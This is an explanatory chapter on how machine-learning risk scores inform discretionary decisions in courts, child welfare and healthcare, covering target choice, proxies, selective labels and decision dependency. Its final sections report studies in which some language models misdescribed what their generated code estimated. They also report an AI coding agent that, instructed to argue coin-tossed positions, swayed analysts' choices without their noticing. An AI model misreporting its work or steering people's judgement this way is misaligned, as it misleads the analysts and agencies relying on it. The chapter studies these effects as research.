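# Machine-learning predictions in discretionary decisions: model design, human judgement and over-reliance

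## What a prediction does in a discretionary decision

Public agencies make many decisions about individuals that depend partly on what is likely to happen next. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. A child-protection supervisor decides whether to send a caseworker to a family's home, a housing service decides who gets one of its few subsidised flats, and a job centre decides which jobseekers to put on a training course. Many agencies in these fields now give their staff a statistical prediction and leave the decision to them. The prediction is usually either a risk score, which is a model's numerical estimate of how likely a stated outcome is, or a need ranking, which orders people by a model's estimate of how much they need a service. Over 60 per cent of Americans live in places that use risk tools in pretrial release decisions, according to a 2019 count cited in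 *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

A machine-learning model is a formula that a computer fits to past cases. Developers supply records of people and what later happened to them, and the computer searches for the version of the formula that would have predicted those outcomes with the least error. Courts mostly use simpler models. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, identified only one advanced machine-learning system in use for criminal risk assessment, at the Pennsylvania parole board. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used pretrial tool, adds up points for nine factors, with weights that appear to come from logistic regression, a much older statistical method. The difference matters less to the person deciding than it may seem, because both kinds of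 model produce a number and that person must work out how to act on it.

### What the law leaves to a person

A discretionary decision is a choice that law or policy leaves to a person, who must weigh several considerations in the individual case. *The Discretion of the Judge*, a lecture by the English appeal judge Bingham, defines discretion narrowly. In Bingham's view, judges have no discretion in finding the facts or ruling on the law. Those tasks call for judgment, and the judge must get them right as best the evidence allows. Discretion begins afterwards, when the judge considers what would be fair and just in the particular case and chooses between orders, penalties or remedies. Bingham was not writing about statistics, but the same division applies to risk scores. A risk score estimates whether a defendant will come back to court, which is a question with a right answer, though nobody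 knows it yet. The judge still has to use discretion to decide what to do with a defendant who has a one-in-four chance of staying away.

A hypothetical county hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect receives 200 calls a week, and the county's caseworkers have time to visit 80 families. For each call, a screening supervisor reads the call-taker's notes and decides whether to send a caseworker. Since last year, the supervisor has also seen a score, which is a model's estimate, based on county records, of the chance that a court will place the child in foster care within two years. A teacher reports that a seven-year-old keeps coming to school hungry, and the score is 15 per cent.

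Whether a prediction of 15 per cent justifies a visit depends on how much worse the county considers a missed child than a needless visit. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a foster placement always stands for harm that a visit would have prevented, and let p be the chance of that harm. The expected loss is p times the loss from a missed child if nobody visits, and (1 − p) times the loss from a needless visit if somebody does. A county that counts a missed child as nine times as bad as a needless visit should visit whenever 9p > 1 − p, or when p is above 10 per cent. At four to one, the condition becomes 4p > 1 − p and the cut-off rises to 20 per cent. The seven-year-old, at 15 per cent, therefore gets a visit at nine to one but not at four to one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of such a threshold a normative matter, and more data would not settle it. In practice, the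 cut-off often depends on the budget. If the county can make only 80 visits, it is the predicted risk of the family ranked eightieth.

The supervisor has to consider more than the score. State law may require a visit whenever a caller reports an injury to an infant, whatever the score. The teacher may mention that the child's grandmother moved in last week and has started cooking, which no county database records. A visit also frightens some families and can discourage them from asking for help later. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, argue more generally that predicting risk and making policy decisions are distinct tasks, because decision-makers have to weigh risk against other goals. Judges who decide on pretrial release must also protect the defendant's liberty, and officials who hand out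 government loans must support low-income applicants as well as avoid defaults.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) recounts Stevenson and Doleac's finding that, after Virginia introduced risk scores for felony sentencing, judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. The judges need not have misjudged the risk, because youth can reduce a defendant's blame while raising the predicted risk.

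### From old records to a new outcome

Several steps connect the county's old case files to the decision about the hungry seven-year-old. A model uses past records to produce an output, which appears on a display. A person considers it alongside everything else and makes a decision. That decision helps produce an outcome, which later becomes another record. Four letters are enough to represent this process.

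| Symbol | Meaning | At the hotline |
|---|---|---|
| X | Recorded features, which the model uses | Earlier reports about the family, the children's ages, past contact with the agency |
| U | Private information, which the decision-maker has and the model lacks | The grandmother who moved in last week |
| Y | The outcome | Foster placement within two years |
| D | The decision | Visit or no visit |

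The model computes f(X), an estimate of the probability of Y given X. Using the same letters, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the human prediction as a function of X, U and noise. Noise here means cues, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue, that sway a judgement while carrying little or no information. The person therefore has information from U that the model lacks, but can also be misled by noise. The decision D depends on the person's prediction and also on aims that none of the four variables represents, such as retribution in a sentencing court.

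D also affects Y. A visit may prevent or hasten the placement whose likelihood the model was estimating, so a score for how likely harm is differs from a score for how much a visit would help. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that an agency which installs a predictive model is changing a policy, and should judge the model by what happens to people afterwards. They collect cases in which the process failed at different points. A widely used hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67 per cent of the patients who had it while producing alerts on 18 per cent of all patients, so the failure began with the prediction. Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout seems to have had weak or no effects on student success. But in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme built on student data raised graduation rates by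 7 percentage points. The trial tested the predictions and the advisers' work together, so it cannot show how much the predictions contributed.

### Three separate questions

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that arguments about these tools tend to conflate: how well the model predicts, whether it predicts better than people do, and whether people decide better when they have it. An answer to one does not settle the others. The hotline's model might predict foster placements fairly well and still do no better than an experienced supervisor. It might predict better than every supervisor in the county and change nothing because they ignore it. Supervisors might also follow it faithfully and make worse decisions than before, if it is least accurate on the calls where their own information was good.

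Calibration is one of the two measures most used in the literature to judge how well a model predicts. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 per cent of the cases to which it gives a 10 per cent chance of an outcome will have that outcome. The supervisor needs calibration to compare a score with a cut-off, yet few validation studies in criminal justice report it.

The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well the scores rank cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the outcome occurred has a higher score than a randomly chosen case in which it did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ordering. If the county halved every score on the screen, the AUC would not change, but the scores would no longer be calibrated.

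Pretrial tools rank defendants by risk moderately well. Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*, reviewed 11 studies of six instruments and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, tested the PSA on 10,872 felony cases from two judicial districts in New Mexico and found similar AUCs of 0.713 for court appearance and 0.678 for new criminal activity. But the tool's separate yes-or-no flag for violent crime reached only 0.584, which is poor by the field's usual benchmarks.

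Ninety per cent of defendants with the lowest score for missing court appeared, compared with 48.5 per cent of those with the highest. The difference is large, but nearly half of the "highest-risk" group still came to court. About 13 in 100 defendants with the violence flag went on to new violent criminal activity, compared with about 5 in 100 of the rest. A judge who took the flag to mean "this person will commit a violent crime" would be wrong roughly seven times in eight. Some of these defendants were under pretrial supervision, which may have lowered the rates, but hardly by enough to make that interpretation correct.

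### Clinicians against formulas

The oldest of these disputes is over whether a formula predicts better than a person, and it began with parole. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each man, such as the nature of the crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists who made their own forecasts were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided.

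The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared "clinical" prediction, in which an expert combines the facts in their head, with "statistical" prediction, in which a fixed rule combines them. The expert was not clearly more accurate in any of the roughly 20 comparisons available to Meehl. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covered 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole violation and business failure. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the expert was more accurate in 8. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more. The formula's advantage was modest, about 10 per cent on average according to *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*,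 by Grove, Zald and colleagues.

Grove and Meehl argue that a crude count can match a trained psychiatrist because people weight the facts badly and, worse, do not stick to their own weights. Their best illustration is a study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted an equation to each clinician's ratings, mistakes included. Every equation predicted the actual diagnosis better than the clinician it modelled, because it applied the same weights consistently.

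The best objection concerns U, and Meehl raised it first. Suppose an equation gives a professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but we then learn that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Nobody would still rely on the equation. Grove and Meehl grant this, but reply that expert and formula are right equally often when they agree, so experts would be more accurate overall if they were usually right when they disagreed with the formula. The studies show that experts are not more accurate overall. On this view, most supposed broken legs are not comparable to the professor's. Unlike a hip cast, a caseworker's sense that a mother has "turned a corner" is neither plain to see nor certain in its effect.

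The reply is strong against experts who generally trust their own departures from the formula, but weaker against the rare, well-founded override, as Grove and Meehl concede. Many disagreements in the data come from experts weighting ordinary facts carelessly, and these could hide a small number of genuine broken-leg cases, in which the expert knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. Grove and Meehl suggest that experts might improve on the formula by overriding it only on very clear grounds, but they knew of no study that had tested this.

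Their tally also covers only prediction. If a parole board considers a man risky but releases him because it thinks he has served long enough, it has made no forecasting error, but a researcher who infers forecasts from decisions would record one. Economists call this the omitted-payoff problem. It complicates most field comparisons of judges with algorithms, as does the fact that nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

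### Why a person still decides

Grove and Meehl attribute the professions' resistance to fear for jobs, wounded self-image and, above all, poor scientific training. They are probably partly right, but agencies that keep a person in charge also have better reasons. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) names individualised justice, the greater legitimacy people may see in a human decision, and due process, which in many circumstances entitles a person to review by an impartial decision-maker when the government acts.

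Even firm supporters of the tools treat a score as only one input to a decision. In *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) argue that judges who have only a few minutes to assess a defendant do worse without an instrument than with one, and that instruments should be compared with unaided judgement rather than perfection. They also hold that a score should never be the sole basis for a release decision or replace the judge. Severson and colleagues likewise recommend that New Mexico keep using the PSA as one component alongside judicial discretion and the circumstances of the case.

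Conflicts can still arise under this arrangement. Grove and Meehl criticised professionals who said that they "use both" methods: if the equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant. An agency that gives its supervisor the last word has settled who prevails in such a conflict, but not when the supervisor should depart from the score or how to tell sound use of it from over-reliance. Over-reliance means giving a prediction more weight than its information and the aims of the decision justify.

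A good risk score can improve a person's estimate of risk and also change how much that risk counts in their decision. People who argue for using scores usually assume only the first effect. Green and Chen found both among 2,140 members of the American public, recruited online, who made simulated decisions about pretrial release and home-improvement loans. They measured how likely participants were to detain a defendant or refuse a loan at a given level of risk as the participants themselves perceived it. The scores made participants' predictions more accurate. In the pretrial task, they also made participants react more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 per cent. In the loan task, participants became more cautious at every level of perceived risk and gave out 8.3 per cent less aid.

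The participants in that experiment were laypeople, and judges may behave differently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the first randomised field trial of a risk tool with judges. Judges who received the PSA's recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, and their error rates on reoffending did not differ significantly from those in cases decided without the tool.

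## Choosing what the model predicts

The 15 per cent on the hotline supervisor's screen is the chance of a foster placement within two years. The county wants to know which children will come to harm, but it records only calls, visits and court orders, not harm itself, so the model's developers trained it to predict a recorded outcome, foster placement, instead. That outcome is the target variable. It is also a proxy, because it stands in for the harm the county cares about more.

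The supervisor sees the score and perhaps a label such as "family risk". If the model predicts court removal, anyone who reads the score as the chance of harm will overestimate the risk for some children and underestimate it for others. A child whose parents neglect them for years but whom no court ever removes is recorded in the training data as a good outcome, while a child removed from parents whose main problem was that they couldn't afford rent is recorded as a bad one. Weighing the score carefully does not help, because it may be an accurate estimate of something other than what the supervisor wants to know.

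### How a goal becomes a column of data

Developers tend to settle on a prediction target in small steps. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe one case from six months of fieldwork at a large American e-commerce company. A subsidiary they call CarCorp sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. A manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Some colleagues thought quality depended on a person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer would finance.

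Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had financed, so the team could not train a model on dealers' decisions. It used credit scores instead, which strongly influence those decisions and which CarCorp had, as rough ranges, for about a tenth of its leads. Market research suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the models were to predict whether a lead's score was above 500 instead of whether the lead was good. They failed even at this. Many people were in a range from 476 to 525, which includes scores on both sides of the cutoff. The models sorted these people little better than chance, and CarCorp halted the project.

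Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. The credit score stood for the dealer's decision, which stood for the person's chance of getting a loan, which stood for the lead's quality. Each proxy was a reasonable response to missing data. But if the model had worked, dealers paying for "high-quality" leads would have had no way to tell that the label was based on a prediction of whether someone's credit score was above or below 500.

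For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare. Measurement theory calls for defining a concept first and then collecting data that capture it, but the interviewees mostly started with whatever data they had. When they considered a possible target, they asked whether it was valid (measured what they wanted to measure), whether a model could predict it well, whether it was simple, what resources it would require, and whether the model would still work at another school or hospital.

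Interviewees often put predictive performance ahead of validity. Several had firm minimums for performance, and one used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether to go on with a project. Guerdan and colleagues think this is because performance can be expressed as a single number, while assessing validity takes several kinds of evidence. This favours outcomes that are easy to predict. One interviewee who worked on diabetes predicted heart problems rather than kidney problems for this reason. A clinician who saw a "diabetes complications" score built that way could not tell from the score that it left out kidney problems.

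Some targets come from earlier projects. One interviewee suggested predicting whether university applicants would get a grade average above 3.0, because other teams had done so. Another was building a tool to mark essays out of six. They adopted the field's most prominent accuracy measure, then found that the resulting model never gave a six. Some students would not accept a lower mark and wrote 30 to 60 attempts at an essay.

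Some of these compromises were thought through. A data scientist at a maths-tutoring company decided against extra tests that would have given a better target, because they would have taken up pupils' lesson time. The data scientist considered the application low-stakes and said university admissions might call for a stricter standard. All 15 interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks, and none worked on courts or child protection. The interviews therefore show how people make these choices, but not how often agencies make bad ones.

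### Cost in place of need

The best-documented case of a misleading proxy comes from American healthcare. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help from nurses and easier access to appointments. To find these patients, they use commercial algorithms that predict how much each patient's care will cost next year, on the reasoning that sick people cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for its programme. It sent the scores of patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

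The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but it was a much worse guide to their health. At the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients generated about $1,800 less in medical costs a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm correctly predicted these lower costs, and the hospital took them to mean lower need. The researchers calculated that admitting equally sick patients of both races would have raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

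The researchers then trained models on the same data to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-scoring 3 per cent when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The models differed far less in how well they identified costly and ill patients. The researchers also worked with the algorithm's manufacturer to test a target that combined health with cost. This cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score by 84 per cent.

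A doctor who doubted the original score and checked it against patients' bills would have found nothing wrong, because a score is calibrated to its target and the bills were the target. Diagnosed conditions are also a proxy. People who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so the new target probably still understates some patients' needs, but it is much closer to what the programme was for.

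Cost was recorded accurately, even though it was the wrong quantity to predict, but records in criminal justice are often inaccurate. Developers use arrests as a proxy for crimes, and Passi and Barocas point out that police do not arrest people of different races at rates that reflect how often they offend. Developers normally test a model on a held-out part of the same records, so a model that has learned to predict biased arrests will pass the test. Performance figures based on those records cannot reveal the bias, so a judge would need information from outside the data about how the police make arrests.

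Passi and Barocas add that models may predict some targets less accurately for one group than for another because the available features are less informative about that group. They conclude that the choice of target can prevent unfairness as well as cause it. The hospital's numbers support this conclusion, since changing the target helped Black patients more than most adjustments to the model could have.

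### Missing outcomes and missing aims

Some outcomes are never recorded, such as whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court if released. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, gave this problem its name. A "label" is the recorded outcome that a model learns from, and labels are selective when a decision, such as whether to jail a defendant, determines which cases get one.

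Missing labels can bias a model because judges decide whom to release partly on information that the model lacks. They would do little harm if judges released people at random, or only on the basis of facts that the model also has. Suppose a judge sees 100 young defendants with identical records. The judge releases the 50 who have a parent or employer in the courtroom promising to get them to their next hearing, and jails the rest. Five of the released defendants miss court, and 20 of the jailed defendants would have done so if released. The true rate of missed hearings for the whole group is 25 per cent, but a model trained on the released defendants would predict 10 per cent.

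That score will mislead a later judge most when the defendant has nobody in the courtroom. The judge reads "10 per cent" as the rate for young people with this record, but it applies only to those who also have a supportive parent. Developers who filled in the missing outcomes by counting jailed defendants as people who had not missed court would make the problem worse, because the estimate would fall to 5 per cent.

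Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a way to test a model even though outcomes are missing for jailed defendants. It requires a court that assigns cases to judges roughly at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researcher starts with the people whom the most lenient judges released, since their outcomes are known. The researcher then counts those the model rates as riskiest as jailed, until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compares how many of the defendants released under each failed. This avoids guessing what a jailed person would have done, but it cannot evaluate a model that would release people whom even the lenient judges jailed.

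Even an accurate and complete target can leave out part of what the decision is meant to achieve. This is how the omitted-payoff problem arises when a designer chooses a target. At the hotline, two families may both have a 15 per cent chance of foster placement, but in one the child is going hungry, which almost never leads to a placement on its own. Both calls get the same score, so a supervisor who ranks calls by score unintentionally disregards the county's aim of addressing hunger.

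Some American universities predict how large a discount each applicant needs to enrol. Passi and Barocas quote an account in which a university takes a $20,000 scholarship that would have paid for one needy student, splits it among four richer ones who would otherwise go elsewhere, and gains an extra $240,000 in fees over four years. Even if the prediction is accurate, it serves the university's income and leaves out the aim of admitting poor students. If the university had instead looked for the most diverse class that could reach a given graduation rate, the same data would have produced different offers.

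Designers can respond by combining several outcomes into one target, such as a weighted sum of the chances of foster placement, a hospital visit for an injury and chronic absence from school. This broadens what the model predicts, but setting the weights is a policy choice. Someone has to decide how many weeks of missed school are as bad as an injury, and a supervisor who sees only the total cannot see or dispute that decision. Two of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees gave up on models with several outcomes for practical reasons, one because they were hard to explain and the other because the code was unreliable. Separate scores for separate outcomes, as in the Public Safety Assessment, let the judge decide how much each outcome matters, but also give the judge more to consider.

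### Earlier decisions inside the data

The county can follow every family reported to the hotline, visited or not, so no outcomes are missing. However, its earlier decisions to visit families changed some of the outcomes in the training data, a problem called decision dependency.

To see what it does to a score, let D be 1 if a caseworker visited the family and 0 if not. Each family has two possible outcomes, Y(1) with a visit and Y(0) without one, and the county only ever sees one of the two. A supervisor who is deciding whether to send someone wants to know what will happen if nobody goes. That is E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without a visit for families with recorded features X. A model trained on all the county's records learns E[Y | X] instead, the average outcome given whatever supervisors used to do:

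E[Y | X] = P(D = 1 | X) × E[Y(1) | X, D = 1] + P(D = 0 | X) × E[Y(0) | X, D = 0]

Suppose the records distinguish two groups of families. In group A, 40 per cent of children will enter foster care if nobody visits, and 10 per cent will if a caseworker visits. Supervisors recognised the danger and sent caseworkers to 90 per cent of these families. In group B, 20 per cent of children will enter foster care if nobody visits, and supervisors sent caseworkers to none of the families.

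| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if left alone | 40% | 20% |
| Risk if visited | 10% | Unknown |
| Share visited in the past | 90% | 0% |
| Risk in the county's records | 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13% | 20% |

The model gives group A a 13 per cent risk and group B 20 per cent, so it ranks B above A, although A's children would be in twice as much danger without visits. Group A's predicted risk is low because the visits worked. If the supervisor follows the ranking and sends caseworkers to group B instead, the rate in group A will rise from 13 towards 40 per cent. A model retrained on the new records would rank group A first again, but only after the placements had happened.

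The county could not have found the problem by checking the score's accuracy, because 13 per cent of group A's past cases ended in placement, exactly as predicted.

In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, published in 2020, Coston, Mishler and colleagues showed that child-welfare models built on recorded outcomes make this mistake, and flag as low-risk the very families who responded well to intervention. Their repair is simple to state. To predict what happens without a visit, the developer trains the model only on families whom nobody visited. In symbols:

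E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, D = 0] = E[Y | X, D = 0]

Caseworkers visited 900 of the 1,000 families in group A. Of the 100 they did not visit, 40 had a child placed in care, so the repaired model predicts the group's true risk of 40 per cent and ranks A above B. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, list two other ways to estimate the same quantity. One keeps all the records, includes the visit as an input, and sets it to "no visit" when making predictions. The other weights each unvisited family by one divided by its chance of not being visited. In group A that chance is a tenth, so each of the 100 families counts ten times, and the 40 placements become 400 in 1,000.

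All three methods rest on the same assumptions. The most demanding is conditional ignorability, which means that among families with the same recorded features, those whom supervisors visited were no more or less at risk than those they left alone. The first equals sign in the equation above holds only if this is true. The second requires consistency, which means that an unvisited family's recorded outcome is the outcome it would have without a visit. Some families of every kind must also have gone unvisited (overlap), and a visit to one family must not change what happens to another.

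Ignorability is implausible at a hotline, because supervisors act on information that only they have. They might have skipped a tenth of group A because those callers mentioned a grandmother who had moved in. If only 25 per cent of these better-protected families had a child placed in care, the repaired model would estimate 25 per cent for the whole group, when the truth is 40. That is still closer than the unrepaired model's estimate, which would now be 11.5 per cent. But the more skilfully supervisors used their private information, the more a model trained on their decisions will underestimate the danger.

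Overlap fails for any kind of family that the county always visits. If state law requires a visit whenever a caller reports an injury to an infant, the data include no unvisited families of that kind. This gap matters little, because the county must visit those families whatever the model predicts. It matters more when the county always visited out of informal habit and now hopes to relax that habit, because the model would have to extrapolate from other families to predict what happens without a visit.

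The repair also changes how a county should test its model. A county that chose the model that best matched all its past records would choose the faulty one, because the repaired model predicts a 40 per cent risk for a group in which 13 per cent of children entered care. Coston and colleagues therefore developed ways to evaluate a model against outcomes without the intervention.

### Risk or benefit

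Even if a model estimates E[Y(0) | X] correctly, the families it ranks as most at risk without a visit may not be those a visit would help most. The expected benefit of a visit is the reduction in the probability of foster care, E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]. For group A, that is 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points. Suppose that in another group, C, 60 per cent of children enter foster care without a visit and 55 per cent with one, perhaps because the parents have problems a caseworker cannot fix. Group C has the highest risk, but 100 visits would prevent about 5 placements there, compared with about 30 in group A.

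The county doesn't know how much visits would benefit group B, because it never visited any of those families. The benefit can't be more than 20 points, since visits can't prevent more placements than would have happened without them. Group A should therefore still come first if the aim is to prevent as many placements as possible.

A county may not aim to visit the children whom visits would help most. It might think that it owes most to the children in greatest danger, even if visits help them less, or want to visit those children in order to remove them sooner. Job centres face the same choice because, as Zhang and Coston note, they can give priority either to the jobseekers with the poorest prospects or to those who would gain most from a course. Statistics cannot settle which is right, but caseworkers should be told which of the two a list headed "priority" shows.

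Benefit is also much harder to estimate than risk. The county would need data on similar families both with and without visits, and ignorability would have to hold for both groups. The errors in the two estimates also combine, and can easily be larger than a small benefit. Randomised trials would make the two groups comparable but wouldn't stop the errors from combining, and few agencies would agree to choose at random which at-risk children get no visit.

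*Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, by Athey, Keleher and Spiess, reports such a trial in a lower-stakes setting. It studied reminders to more than 53,000 college students to renew their financial aid applications. Targeting the students least likely to renew on their own, as a risk score would suggest, was a poor use of the reminders. Targeting students with middling chances of renewing worked best. A reminder is a much weaker intervention than a caseworker's visit, so the pattern may not carry over to child protection. But the trial shows that an agency can predict risk well and still send help to people who benefit little from it.

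### The case against predicting at all

Some researchers doubt whether agencies should use these predictions at all, because so many things can go wrong with a target. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues made the fullest case for this doubt in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), which examines the use of machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them on that basis. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight consequential systems to study closely, and tested each against a set of criticisms. These included several problems covered in this chapter, such as poor proxies and the gap between a good prediction and a good decision. They also argue that people's lives are hard to predict by any method, and that giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up much of the time and money that automation was meant to save.

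They found that every criticism applied to all eight systems and would be hard to resolve through redesign. They argue that developers should have to justify such a system, rather than critics having to prove that it does harm.

An agency without a model still has to make decisions. If the county switches off its score, the supervisor falls back on unaided judgement or an older rule, and both have similar problems. Judges see outcomes only for the defendants they release, and a model's data have the same gap. A supervisor who has watched group A do well for years may come to think of those families as safe. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin defend pretrial instruments by comparing them with such alternatives, and Grove and Meehl's tally suggests that a formula will often do better.

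When a formula beats a judge, it does so at predicting the chosen target, such as arrests. It may only have learned more precisely where the police patrol, and the comparison does not show that it is better at forecasting crime. The comparison also leaves out alternatives that do not depend on forecasts. A rule that every report of an injured infant gets a visit can be too broad or too narrow, but anyone can read it and argue with it, and it is not presented as a fact about a particular family's future.

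The objection is stronger the further the target is from the aim. It is weakest for missed court dates, because the court wants to know whether the defendant will appear and records exactly that. The main remaining difficulty there is selective labels. The objection is much stronger for child welfare, where harm is largely unrecorded, past visits have changed the outcomes, and the people with most at stake did not choose to be in the data. Its conclusion about who should bear the burden of proof seems right in both cases, because only the agency and its developers can see how they chose the target.

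### When a language model writes the model

Analysts increasingly hand parts of this work to large language models, which can write the code for a predictive model from a short description. In 2026, Zhang and Coston tested whether these systems choose the right target when the prediction will inform a decision. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of a problem, a list of the variables and ten example rows, and asked for code. The tasks were care management for patients, job training, and child-welfare screening based on a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In all three, the right target was the outcome without the intervention, and Zhang and Coston checked whether the code used one of the three repairs or trained on everybody.

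When given no hint about the problem, the six models that Zhang and Coston tested in August never got child welfare or healthcare right. Five newer models, available in September, were right in 23 per cent of responses on child welfare and 2 per cent on healthcare. On job training, the older models were right in 20 per cent of responses and the newer ones in 78 per cent. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better on job training because causal inference researchers have written so much about that dataset, and this writing may have been in the models' training data. Results also differed widely between two models from the same company. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got child welfare right in 24 of 30 attempts and its Claude Fable 5.1 in 7.

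Many responses described the problem but did not fix it. Among the newer models, this happened in 57 per cent of responses to the child-welfare task when the prompt gave no hint. Most of these warned the reader that the code did not estimate risk without intervention. A few responses misdescribed what their code estimated. One used data on both visited and unvisited families to train its model, then wrongly described the output as the risk "if a case were not screened in". An analyst who read only the explanation would have passed the error on to the county.

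When the request also explained in ordinary language how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions, the newer models used a valid procedure in 448 of 450 responses, even though the request did not name the target. With the same explanation, the older models did so in only 51 to 57 per cent of responses. They needed explicit instructions to reach 99 or 100 per cent.

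These figures measure whether the code used an accepted procedure. Zhang and Coston did not run the code. The procedure is correct only if its assumptions hold, and the responses seldom stated them. Among responses that trained on untreated cases when told to, 21 per cent of those from newer models named an assumption, compared with 2 per cent from older models. The healthcare task also used cost as its outcome, so a response could get full marks for handling past enrolment and still rank patients by cost, the proxy that misled the hospital in Obermeyer and colleagues' study.

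The analyst who writes the request therefore still matters a great deal, provided that the request reflects the analyst's own judgement. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether analysts' requests do reflect their own judgement. Fifty practitioners of causal inference were given an AI coding agent, which is a language model that can carry out an analysis over many steps, and a dataset from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate whether an advisory programme had helped farms and recommend whether to expand or end it.

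In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), participants faced four choices, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure the outcome as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs. The others were the method of comparison, which farms to cover and how to weight them. For each choice, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favor. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and participants did not know about the coin toss.

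Participants sided with the agent 86 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. Zhang and Coston put the figure at 92 per cent for the outcome measure. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that participants who had already taken a position changed it in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed. Afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments in their own justifications, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

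Both options were defensible in each of these choices. But choosing between yield per hectare and yield per dollar means judging what the cooperative should value, and a coin toss had settled that choice. The coin toss for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, however, the four earlier coin tosses alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. The way participants set up the analysis had largely determined their recommendation, which was what the cooperative cared about, before they came to make it.

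The artificial setting probably raised the figure. The researchers had instructed the agent to take sides, the participants were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. Experts working in their own field might resist the agent more. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used an agent on a data-science hiring test, and those with more expertise slowed down more often to check its output. Participants who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions.

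An analyst's expectations might also influence the agent. When researchers gave agents opposing prior beliefs in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), the agents reported different and often opposite conclusions from the same data. But in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), two coding agents produced almost the same estimates with or without an anti-immigration belief in the prompt, although human researchers who held such beliefs had shifted their estimates. The evidence is too mixed to say how often a county official's hunch would affect a model through an agent.

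Agents have consistent preferences even when nobody assigns them any. Cornelißen reports that when Herdağdelen and colleagues ran their agent without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. If many counties used the same agent to build their screening models, they might all end up with the same target, and few of their analysts would have consciously chosen it.

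## Turning model output into a score, a band or a ranked list

The model at the county hotline computes a decimal for each call, such as 0.1473 for the one about the hungry seven-year-old. Someone at the county or its software supplier decides how to display that number before the supervisor sees it, and every simplification discards some information. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) names this step assessment and treats it as separate from both the prediction and the decision. Assessment means choosing categories and drawing the boundaries between them. The table shows the same call in five common forms.

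| Step | What the supervisor sees | What the step discards |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 15% | Differences smaller than a percentage point |
| Banding | 17 out of 20 | The probability, and all differences within the band |
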